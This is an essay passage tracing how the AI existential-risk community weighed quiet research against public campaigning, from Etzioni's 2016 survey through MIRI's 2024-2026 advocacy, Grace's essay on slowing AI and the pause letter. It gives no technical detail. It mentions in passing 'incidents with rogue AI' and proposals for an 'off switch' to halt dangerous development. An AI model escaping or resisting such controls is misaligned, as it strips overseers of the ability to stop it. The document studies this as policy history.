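Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that standard 74 of the 80 fellows had no reason to worry.

Russell was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", but he was worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had only asked experts when they expected superintelligence, and had inferred from their answers whether they thought it was a threat. They added that Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date, and that people do not ignore climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. They wrote that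 the same numbers would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

The question also didn't measure how likely the fellows thought superintelligence was in the near future. A fellow who saw a 20% chance of it by 2041 and a 50% chance by 2060 would give 2060 as a best single guess and so answer "more than 25 years". The results would then omit the 20% chance of it arriving within 25 years. The table would look the same whether all 54 fellows in that row thought this way or were all certain that superintelligence would not arrive before 2100.

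Dafoe and Russell thought Bostrom had better evidence, because he had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers what human-level AI would do to humanity. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect would be bad or catastrophic. That summary rather favours their case, because it combines "on balance bad" with "existential catastrophe". The average answers, which Muehlhauser had reported two years earlier, sound much less alarming. "On balance good" got 40%, the highest figure, and "existential catastrophe" got 8%. Bostrom asked a better question than Etzioni, but only 29 of the 100 researchers replied, while Etzioni got 80 replies.

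They also objected to Etzioni's complaint that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They argued that an engineer can study how a nuclear power station might melt down without forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity. They also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a good reason to distrust experts who say that something will never happen, but it does not show that the experts were wrong about AI.

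Etzioni's response, dated 2 November, was conciliatory. His article had quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni said he should not have used the quotation, and he had already apologised to Bostrom, who accepted. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. This had been a major concern of his, he wrote, though a recent White House report on AI had partly allayed it. He still disagreed on many details of the argument.

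Etzioni's apparent dispute with Bostrom about AI was partly irritation with newspapers. He had read years of alarming coverage of Bostrom's book and directed his complaint at its author. Coverage of Etzioni's own article was no better. BioEdge ran its report with a caption about Skynet and "those pesky humans", and told readers that Bostrom often predicted that superintelligent AI might enslave them.

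Some people on LessWrong blamed themselves. In a discussion of Etzioni's earlier article *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, one commenter noticed that sceptics kept objecting that a machine can be intelligent without acting on its own account. "If we're right about this, we're not communicating very well," the commenter wrote, and thought the objection would have been harder to make against a rigorous argument from intelligence to autonomy than against stories about paperclips.

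### The five fears at the end of 2016

Journalists had distorted the argument, much as they had when CSER opened in 2012. Their coverage annoyed Selman, Krakovna and Etzioni, but it did not keep academics away from the subject. Close to 300 researchers applied for Musk's money after weeks of headlines about robot uprisings, though the several million dollars on offer may have outweighed any embarrassment. Open Philanthropy had worried beforehand that the institute had no public relations professional, but GiveWell recorded that it was pleased with how the publicity around the grants had gone.

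The evidence on the field's standing among scientists was mixed. In October 2014 Scott Alexander argued about this with a physicist who worked in machine learning, and reprinted the exchange in Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI*. Alexander was impressed by how far the idea had come in a decade. Hawking and Musk were taking it seriously, and the *Financial Times* and the *Economist* had reviewed Bostrom's book favourably. The physicist called this advertising, and replied that articles on AI risk by every famous cosmologist would be worthless if AI researchers ignored them. By the physicist's count, MIRI had published only six peer-reviewed papers, and hardly anyone outside its own circle cited them.

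Three months later many of them were paying attention. Tom Dietterich, the president of the AAAI, and Francesca Rossi, the president of the main international AI conference, went to Puerto Rico, signed the letter and won grants. But the letter asked for useful research, and signing it didn't mean endorsing Yudkowsky. Nor did the publicity noticeably change how likely researchers thought a catastrophe was. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* puts the figure at about 7% for technical researchers in 2012 to 2014 and 5% for the survey that Grace and her colleagues ran in 2016. The two surveys asked different people, so the small drop means nothing, but a large rise would have been visible. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that many researchers in the 2016 survey accepted the basic argument, though few thought work on it more valuable than work on the field's other problems.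 Those results came out only in 2017. In 2016 the available evidence was Etzioni's table and the fact that at least one eminent fellow considered Bostrom a demagogue.

The fear that publicity would attract unsuitable recruits looked weakest. The grants went to people such as Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president who planned to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Dietterich, who wanted systems to notice when they met a situation they could not handle. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, whom Yudkowsky had praised in 2013, won a grant for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Open Philanthropy watched the selection closely and thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community.

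But these winners are poor evidence of what publicity does by itself. The institute asked academics for proposals and had experts judge them, which would have kept out cranks regardless of press coverage. Some of the 37 teams had also hardly changed direction. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that other funders would have paid for some of the projects, and a study of AI's economic effects or of autonomous weapons could be justified without Bostrom's argument.

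The people who did not take part may matter more than those who did. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the two rounds of the competition. Open Philanthropy suspected that the paperwork was too long for the money on offer, since the institute had advised finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. It thought this might also partly explain why the winning projects included rather little on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI. But it had no chance to ask the applicants why they withdrew. Fear of ridicule might have put off a few of them, but tedious forms and small budgets could be enough to explain their decision.

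No legislature passed a law on advanced AI in these years. The most prominent demand for a ban came from the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the first open letter. Its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) describes a second open letter, with thousands of signatures, which called for a worldwide ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Governments had not agreed to such a ban by the end of 2016. The White House report that reassured Etzioni came out that October and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Karnofsky, who in May had called premature regulation a real risk, could reasonably have felt relieved, though Open Philanthropy had expected all along that grants like this one would make bad rules less likely.

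By the end of 2016, only the fear of attracting people to AGI had serious evidence behind it, and that evidence came from Musk's actions. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to make AI safe. In December he helped to launch OpenAI with $1 billion in pledges, and it hired Ilya Sutskever, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the January letter as a Google researcher. But an observer in 2016 might still have counted OpenAI as a safety project, and warnings were not the only reason investment in AI was growing. The signers of the January letter had pointed out that even small improvements in AI were now worth large sums, which was drawing in more investment.

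### Hawking, Musk or the book?

People who followed these events closely disagree about which of them mattered. Yudkowsky later argued that Hawking's article of May 2014 failed because it was so careful. Hawking seemed to be trying hard to sound sober, and readers took this as a sign that it was risky to say the wrong thing about AI. Musk, in Yudkowsky's account, blurted out that he could see an apocalypse coming. Journalists called this a gaffe and waited for others to join in, but the mockery never caught on because Musk had a good reputation and AI was visibly improving. Yudkowsky thought this ended the silence about AI risk.

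Someone who worked at MIRI in 2014 broadly agreed with Yudkowsky in a 2022 forum discussion, recalling that Hawking's article had a negligible effect and Musk's remarks a huge one. Yudkowsky might be wrong about the reason, though. Another participant pointed out that Hawking's article came out before *Superintelligence*, while Musk was reacting to the book. Perhaps Musk made an impression because Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had already set out the argument at length for a university press, which gave Musk and the journalists who wrote about him something respectable to point to. If so, the lesson is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's. The person who had worked at MIRI granted that the book had been extremely important, but thought it did little to show the value of respectability, because Bostrom hedged like an academic while discussing scenarios about as strange as any in science fiction.

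Hawking tried both styles. His measured article with three co-authors got little response, while a couple of blunt sentences he gave the BBC seven months later were reported worldwide. This supports Yudkowsky's view, but by December Bostrom's book was a bestseller and Musk had warned of "summoning the demon", so journalists were already looking for the next warning. A careful article by Hawking might have got much more attention then than it had in May.

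Those who disagreed may also have had different audiences in mind. Musk probably did the most to interest the press, but the AI researchers became involved through a conference that the organisers were already planning when he recommended the book. The organisers invited people privately and then asked them to sign a very mild statement. The signatures helped persuade Musk to fund research, and his money produced the wildest headlines but also attracted the applications. The private work and the publicity reinforced each other, so it is hard to credit either one separately.

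These events also only loosely resembled the campaign the strategists had decided against. The public heard from a celebrated physicist and a famous industrialist, and might have treated Yudkowsky quite differently. Doocy's question at the White House in 2023 gives some idea of how. Yet both speakers had some ties to the field. Russell and Tegmark had helped write Hawking's article, and CSER (2015) welcomed Musk's donation as coming from one of its own advisers. Price had wanted eminent advisers so that his centre would not look flaky. They served that purpose, but he could not control what they said.

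Two and a half years is also much too short to test some of the fears. A newspaper can misrepresent a letter within hours, so by 2016 there was plenty of coverage to judge journalists by. But a student who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 and decided to work on AI safety might not have finished a doctorate by then, and the European Commission had not begun to draft the AI Act.

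## Why many gave up quiet work after 2022, and what its defenders reply

By 2020, when the first students inspired by *Superintelligence* could have finished their doctorates, MIRI was losing faith in technical research. That December it announced that the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed", and it spent the next two years looking for another plan. This made publicity more attractive even before anyone at MIRI had new evidence about the public, because a campaign that goes wrong does much less harm if the research it disrupts was going to fail anyway.

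New AI systems then shortened the time MIRI thought it had. In its strategy for 2024, MIRI says that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. In autumn 2023 it polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6; one researcher answered 52. Many LessWrong users had once expected AGI after 2100, which would leave decades to build a field before going to the public, but nine years is too short for that.

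The public also surprised MIRI. Its head of communications wrote in an online discussion in autumn 2023 that MIRI's arguments had failed to persuade people in the technology industry for years, and it had wrongly expected everyone else to react the same way. Now that ordinary people could try GPT-4, they no longer found AGI far-fetched. Many people in the field had never mentioned the danger to friends and family, because they expected to be dismissed or didn't want to frighten anyone. "I think it's time to freak them out," she wrote. Politicians were more receptive too. When MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on AI that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

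Even so, MIRI thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, and that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

### The near-taboo on slowing AI

Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, but she had already been arguing about the subject for many months. It opens with a caricature of the field. People who worry that AI might kill everyone decide to prevent this by designing "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness". They give up after a decade and a half. When somebody suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they aren't delusional.

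She complained that people met enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but dismissed the idea of slowing AI at the first difficulty. If they had treated technical work the same way, she wrote, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up. She agreed with another writer that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject, though she acknowledged that she was judging a large community from one person's experience. She wanted people to think about slowing AI down, but had no strong view on whether anyone should do it.

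She had collected many reasons why people didn't consider slowing down AI. Some told her that a delay would only postpone everyone's death by a few years, or that AI was safer if it advanced quickly and without sudden jumps. Others expected advanced AI to protect humanity from other dangers. She also suspected motives that people were less ready to defend, such as hoping AI would arrive in time to cure their own ageing, or loving technology and not wanting to look like a Luddite. The phrase "slowing down AI" also made people think of sabotage or terrorism, though it could mean asking laboratories to agree on when to pause.

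Grace answered that restraint in developing technology is common. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium and then agreed on guidelines, and hardly anyone tries to clone people, although no international treaty brought that about. Valuable technologies can also stall for years when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These examples are less reassuring about AI, because the world's largest companies are competing to build it, which was never true of human cloning.

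The most common objection was that if careful people slowed down, someone else would win. Grace replied with a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. If only one player builds it, that player takes the other's ten. But if either player builds it, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. The table shows a player's average result.

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival builds |
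| --- | --- | --- |
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start. This differs from an arms race, where building is always the better choice.

With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. At the 5 or 10% that the typical AI researcher gives, both players would be in an ordinary arms race. But Grace made up the payoffs, and in them extinction is no worse than losing to the rival. If the loss from extinction is 1,000 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls to just under 1% and the upper one stays at 90%. Over nearly the whole range of risk, each player should then hold back if the other does. A rival who thinks the risk is negligible will still build, however, so a great deal depends on persuading people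 that it isn't.

Grace guessed that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories might be enough, but admitted that she had little evidence. If correct, her guess would have supported quiet work. Five months later, the heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but their companies kept developing AI.

Her essay influenced MIRI less than it influenced people who had been waiting for someone to make the arguments. A MIRI employee later said it had probably not changed the organisation's views, and gave more credit to Kerry Vaughan, who had begun publicly attacking the taboo in spring 2022. Five years earlier, Vaughan had set out the fidelity model, a standard argument for keeping complicated ideas out of the mass media. By late December MIRI had already joined the calls to stop, mostly on principle and for lack of a better idea. It did not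 become hopeful about policy until 2023.

### Are strangers easier to persuade?

Grace's claim that strangers were easier to persuade than intellectuals close to the field rests on a handful of conversations. A make-up artist ranted to her at length about the dangers of AI. A driver in Santiago excitedly agreed with her and showed her a copy of *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah Harari's book about the future of humanity. Before the pandemic, she had often talked about AI with Uber drivers. She had also explained the risk to her therapist, who she felt took it fairly well.

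All these people had some reason to be agreeable to a customer, unlike a professor arguing on Twitter. Grace called herself "pretty non-confident" about the comparison and thought it might fail in cultures she knew less well, such as China's. MIRI's experience in 2023 supports her, but its staff, like her, were judging from the reactions they happened to get.

A proper test would put the same argument to both groups. The Harvard event came closest. Many of the newcomers left more worried and none of the self-described experts did, but everyone there had chosen to attend, and someone who already has a considered estimate has less reason to change it after one evening. Surveys can at least show whether the public rejects the idea. Pollsters put the wording of the 2023 extinction statement to people in several countries, including the United States, Britain and France, and found that between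 40 and 56% agreed with it and fewer than 13% disagreed. So Grace was probably right that the public is fairly easy to persuade. It is harder to say whether intellectuals near the field are unusually stubborn, because nobody has surveyed them as a group.

Persuading strangers did not mean they would act. One activist recalled getting an appeal posted in Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of 80,000 people who already had a grievance against the technology. Nobody responded. The activist concluded that campaigners should put extinction at the front of everything they do, although it came last of six themes in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues. Neither the Facebook post nor the survey measured how many people each message would bring to a protest.

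### A letter, an article and a bestseller

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 was the first large public challenge to the taboo. It appeared shortly after GPT-4 and called on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and tens of thousands of others signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped.

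Holly Elmore, who organises protests for the campaign group PauseAI, says the Future of Life Institute would never have published the letter if it had "listened to what everybody was telling them in the community" (*Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, a podcast interview by the institute). She thinks the advisers misjudged the public, because polls soon afterwards found majority support for regulating AI and mostly favourable views of a six-month pause.

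Elmore was speaking on the institute's own podcast and didn't name any of the advisers. But her account fits Grace's description of the field, and her interviewer recalled that people interested in AI had long considered a pause "basically a non-option". Polls taken after the letter can't show that it changed anyone's mind, and some advocates of slowing AI are unhappy with it for a different reason. One called it "maximally provocative and minimally impactful", since it alarmed the industry over a proposed pause of only six months.

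Yudkowsky asked for much more in *TIME* that month. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that states should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it. One of the draft's editors later called that wording a mistake, because they had not foreseen how readers would take it. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to "concerned questioning" at the White House. That phrase overstates the concern, since the press secretary and the reporters laughed during the briefing.

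In May 2024 MIRI adopted a policy of blunt communication. It aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI, and said it wanted to "shatter" the range of acceptable opinion, where others hoped to shift it. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She replied that plenty of organisations already did this, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. She also thought that a diluted message could never win a measure as drastic as a worldwide halt. In her view, politicians who did not understand that the danger included their own children would negotiate the law down until it was useless.

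As a fallback, MIRI also asked for an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical controls that would let governments and laboratories stop dangerous work if they later decided to. By 2026 this idea was respectable. Anthropic said that June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI, and the employees' letter in July asked for the means to do it. Zvi thinks so many people could sign the letter partly because it did not spell out the full danger. A mild message therefore won wide support for the smaller demand, but MIRI's case for bluntness was about its larger demand, which hardly any of the companies have accepted.

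Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It was a *New York Times* bestseller, and MIRI says that millions of people have seen interviews with them. They appeared on the BBC and ABC, among other outlets, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January (MIRI 2026). By June the book had been translated into seven languages. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting it than it earned from it, as it had expected.

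These figures show how many people MIRI reached, but MIRI has much less evidence of what those people did next. In its fundraising appeal at the end of 2025, MIRI said it still wanted to hire someone to measure which of its messages worked. When a reader asked which past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, an employee answered that the book "feels like a slam dunk". Members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking, but people often say such things to authors.

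The clearest case of possible influence is Senator Bernie Sanders. Yudkowsky and Soares were among several researchers who briefed him on superintelligence in early 2026. In April he held a public forum on the threat. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes him as saying there that Congress had had "no serious discussion" of it. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. He had also heard from other experts and was already suspicious of large technology companies, so MIRI can claim at most some of the credit.

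MIRI does not claim great success. It said in its June update that *The AI Doc*, a documentary featuring two of its staff, sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days. That was more than the average documentary sells in its entire run, but MIRI wrote that the film had not reached "a critical mass". On its website, MIRI says of its first two decades that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". In a later post, it announced that the global conversation on AI had begun, and mentioned a resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from inside the industry and a series of incidents with rogue AI. Most of these events happened inside AI companies, and MIRI's campaign did not cause the incidents.

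The change of strategy was also a financial risk. At the end of 2024 MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had funded its research would also fund publicity. Its first fundraiser in six years had a target of $6 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant. MIRI raised just over $1.8 million and secured the match, for a total of at most about $3.4 million. It had been spending about $7 million a year.

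### What silence cost

In mid-2023, someone who had read LessWrong for at least ten years asked, in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, why there were no "battle plans in the basement of the pentagon" for the day the world took notice. The writer argued that in twenty years the field could have trained spokespeople, written simple explanations for every audience and made friends in politics. It could also have copied the Federalist Society, which spent decades helping conservative lawyers into influential posts in America. The writer admitted that all this was obvious only in hindsight.

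Several people who replied agreed with much of the criticism. One, who ran a volunteer project explaining AI safety to the public, said the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep". It had many thinkers and few doers, and the thinkers sometimes discouraged the doers from trying to reach a broad audience. An organiser of a 2022 contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk recalled that LessWrong users had objected to it as too political, which discouraged people who wanted to do such work. Most of the entries were also not very good. An AI safety researcher at one of the companies had expected the field's demands to grow gradually as more people came round, and would have wanted some "huge asks" ready had they foreseen such a sudden change.

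MIRI's later difficulties suggest how long the preparation would have taken. In May 2024, more than a year after Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, MIRI still had too little of his time and was looking for a spokesperson to share the work. It did not publish a draft of the treaty it wanted until September 2025, with the book. In the United States that year, AI governance researchers still outnumbered advocates by about three to one. A government that wanted to act on the article in 2023 would have had to work out most of the details itself.

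The other objection to quiet work is that the people whose lives were at stake never got a say, which would be true even if the work had gone perfectly. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the scholarly field that studies human extinction, warns that the field may recommend responses that do more harm than good, and urges it to "democratise its judgement". A forum reader called it patronising to claim that frank talk about AI risk would cause social havoc, and noted that most people had come to understand climate change reasonably well. Another replied that climate change was an example of what worried them, because it had become partisan.

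The strategists described the danger openly in their books and on their websites, but they chose whom to persuade, and for years they made little effort to reach voters. Campaigning doesn't automatically give the public an informed say either. In autumn 2023 the forum user jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Elmore said she was not very concerned if people came away with a picture of AI biased towards danger, because she had room for only a few words and put the warning first. Voters with that picture have a less informed say than Elmore's own argument about consent requires.

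### The case for having waited

Defenders of quiet work reply that for most of those years there was little to ask for. Several people who answered the 2023 question recalled that in the 2000s people usually imagined one clever person building AGI in a basement, whom no law would have stopped. Others said that a media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years, and that voters cared far more about the economy and health care. Some of them saw only with GPT-3 in 2020 that AGI might come from very large models, which only a few companies could afford to train.

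This explains well why nobody had a bill ready in 2015, but less well why there were so few spokespeople and friendly politicians in 2023, since a person who can explain AI on television stays useful as the technology changes. It also doesn't account for the nearly three years between GPT-3 and the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety shows what someone could do with even part of that time. In 2022, before ChatGPT, one of its researchers noticed that well-connected people at a rich person's party were getting anxious about AI. He moved much of his effort from technical work to writing for wider audiences, and held back one finished paper until GPT-4 came out. By spring 2023, the centre was ready to organise the extinction statement.

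A second defence is that a campaign in 2010 or 2015 would probably have failed and used up credibility that the field needed later. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody tried one on a large scale. But the field did recover from a severe loss of credibility in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the most prominent donors to AI safety. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought the collapse had seriously damaged the field's standing with insiders but left "enough to work with". Within months, governments were listening to warnings about extinction. If the field could still get a hearing after a fraud on that scale, it might also have recovered from an unsuccessful leaflet or television interview ten years earlier. However, the field may have recovered because of ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2015.

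Advocates can still lose credibility. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy warned that if the public saw progress on alignment in the next few years, real or apparent, people whose whole case rested on alignment being hard would lose the standing to warn about anything else. A MIRI employee partly agreed, saying they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought someone might solve alignment in time.

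Miles doubted campaigning more generally. By the end of his talk with Elmore he was convinced that pausing AI was better than not pausing, but not that campaigning for a pause was better than keeping quiet. Politics seemed to him so chaotic that an action could easily backfire, and he couldn't summon the fervour that campaigning needs. His sign at a protest that September had read "Careful Now". Elmore knew a protest organiser who was unsure about the pause but confident that asking for one did good. Miles also shared the old fear that warnings advertise AGI. His uncertainty applies equally to keeping quiet, since its effects are also unpredictable, but he was right that technical researchers get feedback on their ideas much faster than campaigners do.

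Not everyone at MIRI agreed that it should change, and Lisa Thiergart, one of its staff, added a dissent to the 2024 strategy. She supported a short campaign for regulation but thought MIRI's strength over the longer term was research. She thought governments needed standards for measuring whether a model was safe, and she expected technical arguments aimed at their scientific advisers and at the laboratories to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

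The strongest defence is that the later campaigns used what quiet work had built. A former FHI staff member recalled a discussion there around 2019 about a growing quarrel between researchers who studied AI's present harms and those who studied its future dangers. Those present expected it to get much worse once AI became a mainstream worry. They had practical ideas for healing it, such as visiting each other's conferences, but when they asked who had time, the answer was "no one". The senior people were busy with work like *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. The former staff member thought the book was still the better use of Ord's time, because people at the United Nations read it and began to think about AI. By this account, the field was held back more by its small size than by timidity, and seeking publicity in 2019 would have taken its few capable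 people away from other work.

The charge that the field had no political contacts was also partly wrong. Someone who had been in Washington for about a year and a half had met perhaps 100 people who worked on AI policy full time or mainly because they wanted it improved, and knew another 10 to 20 well. Most had started before 2022, in ordinary jobs at think tanks and in government, and had had some success in restricting China's access to advanced chips. They tended to put the chance of extinction between 0.5 and 10%, while LessWrong users often put it at 30% or more. The policy workers would therefore not necessarily have lobbied for a halt. The person who had asked why nobody prepared had read LessWrong for ten years without hearing of them, and was encouraged to learn that they existed.
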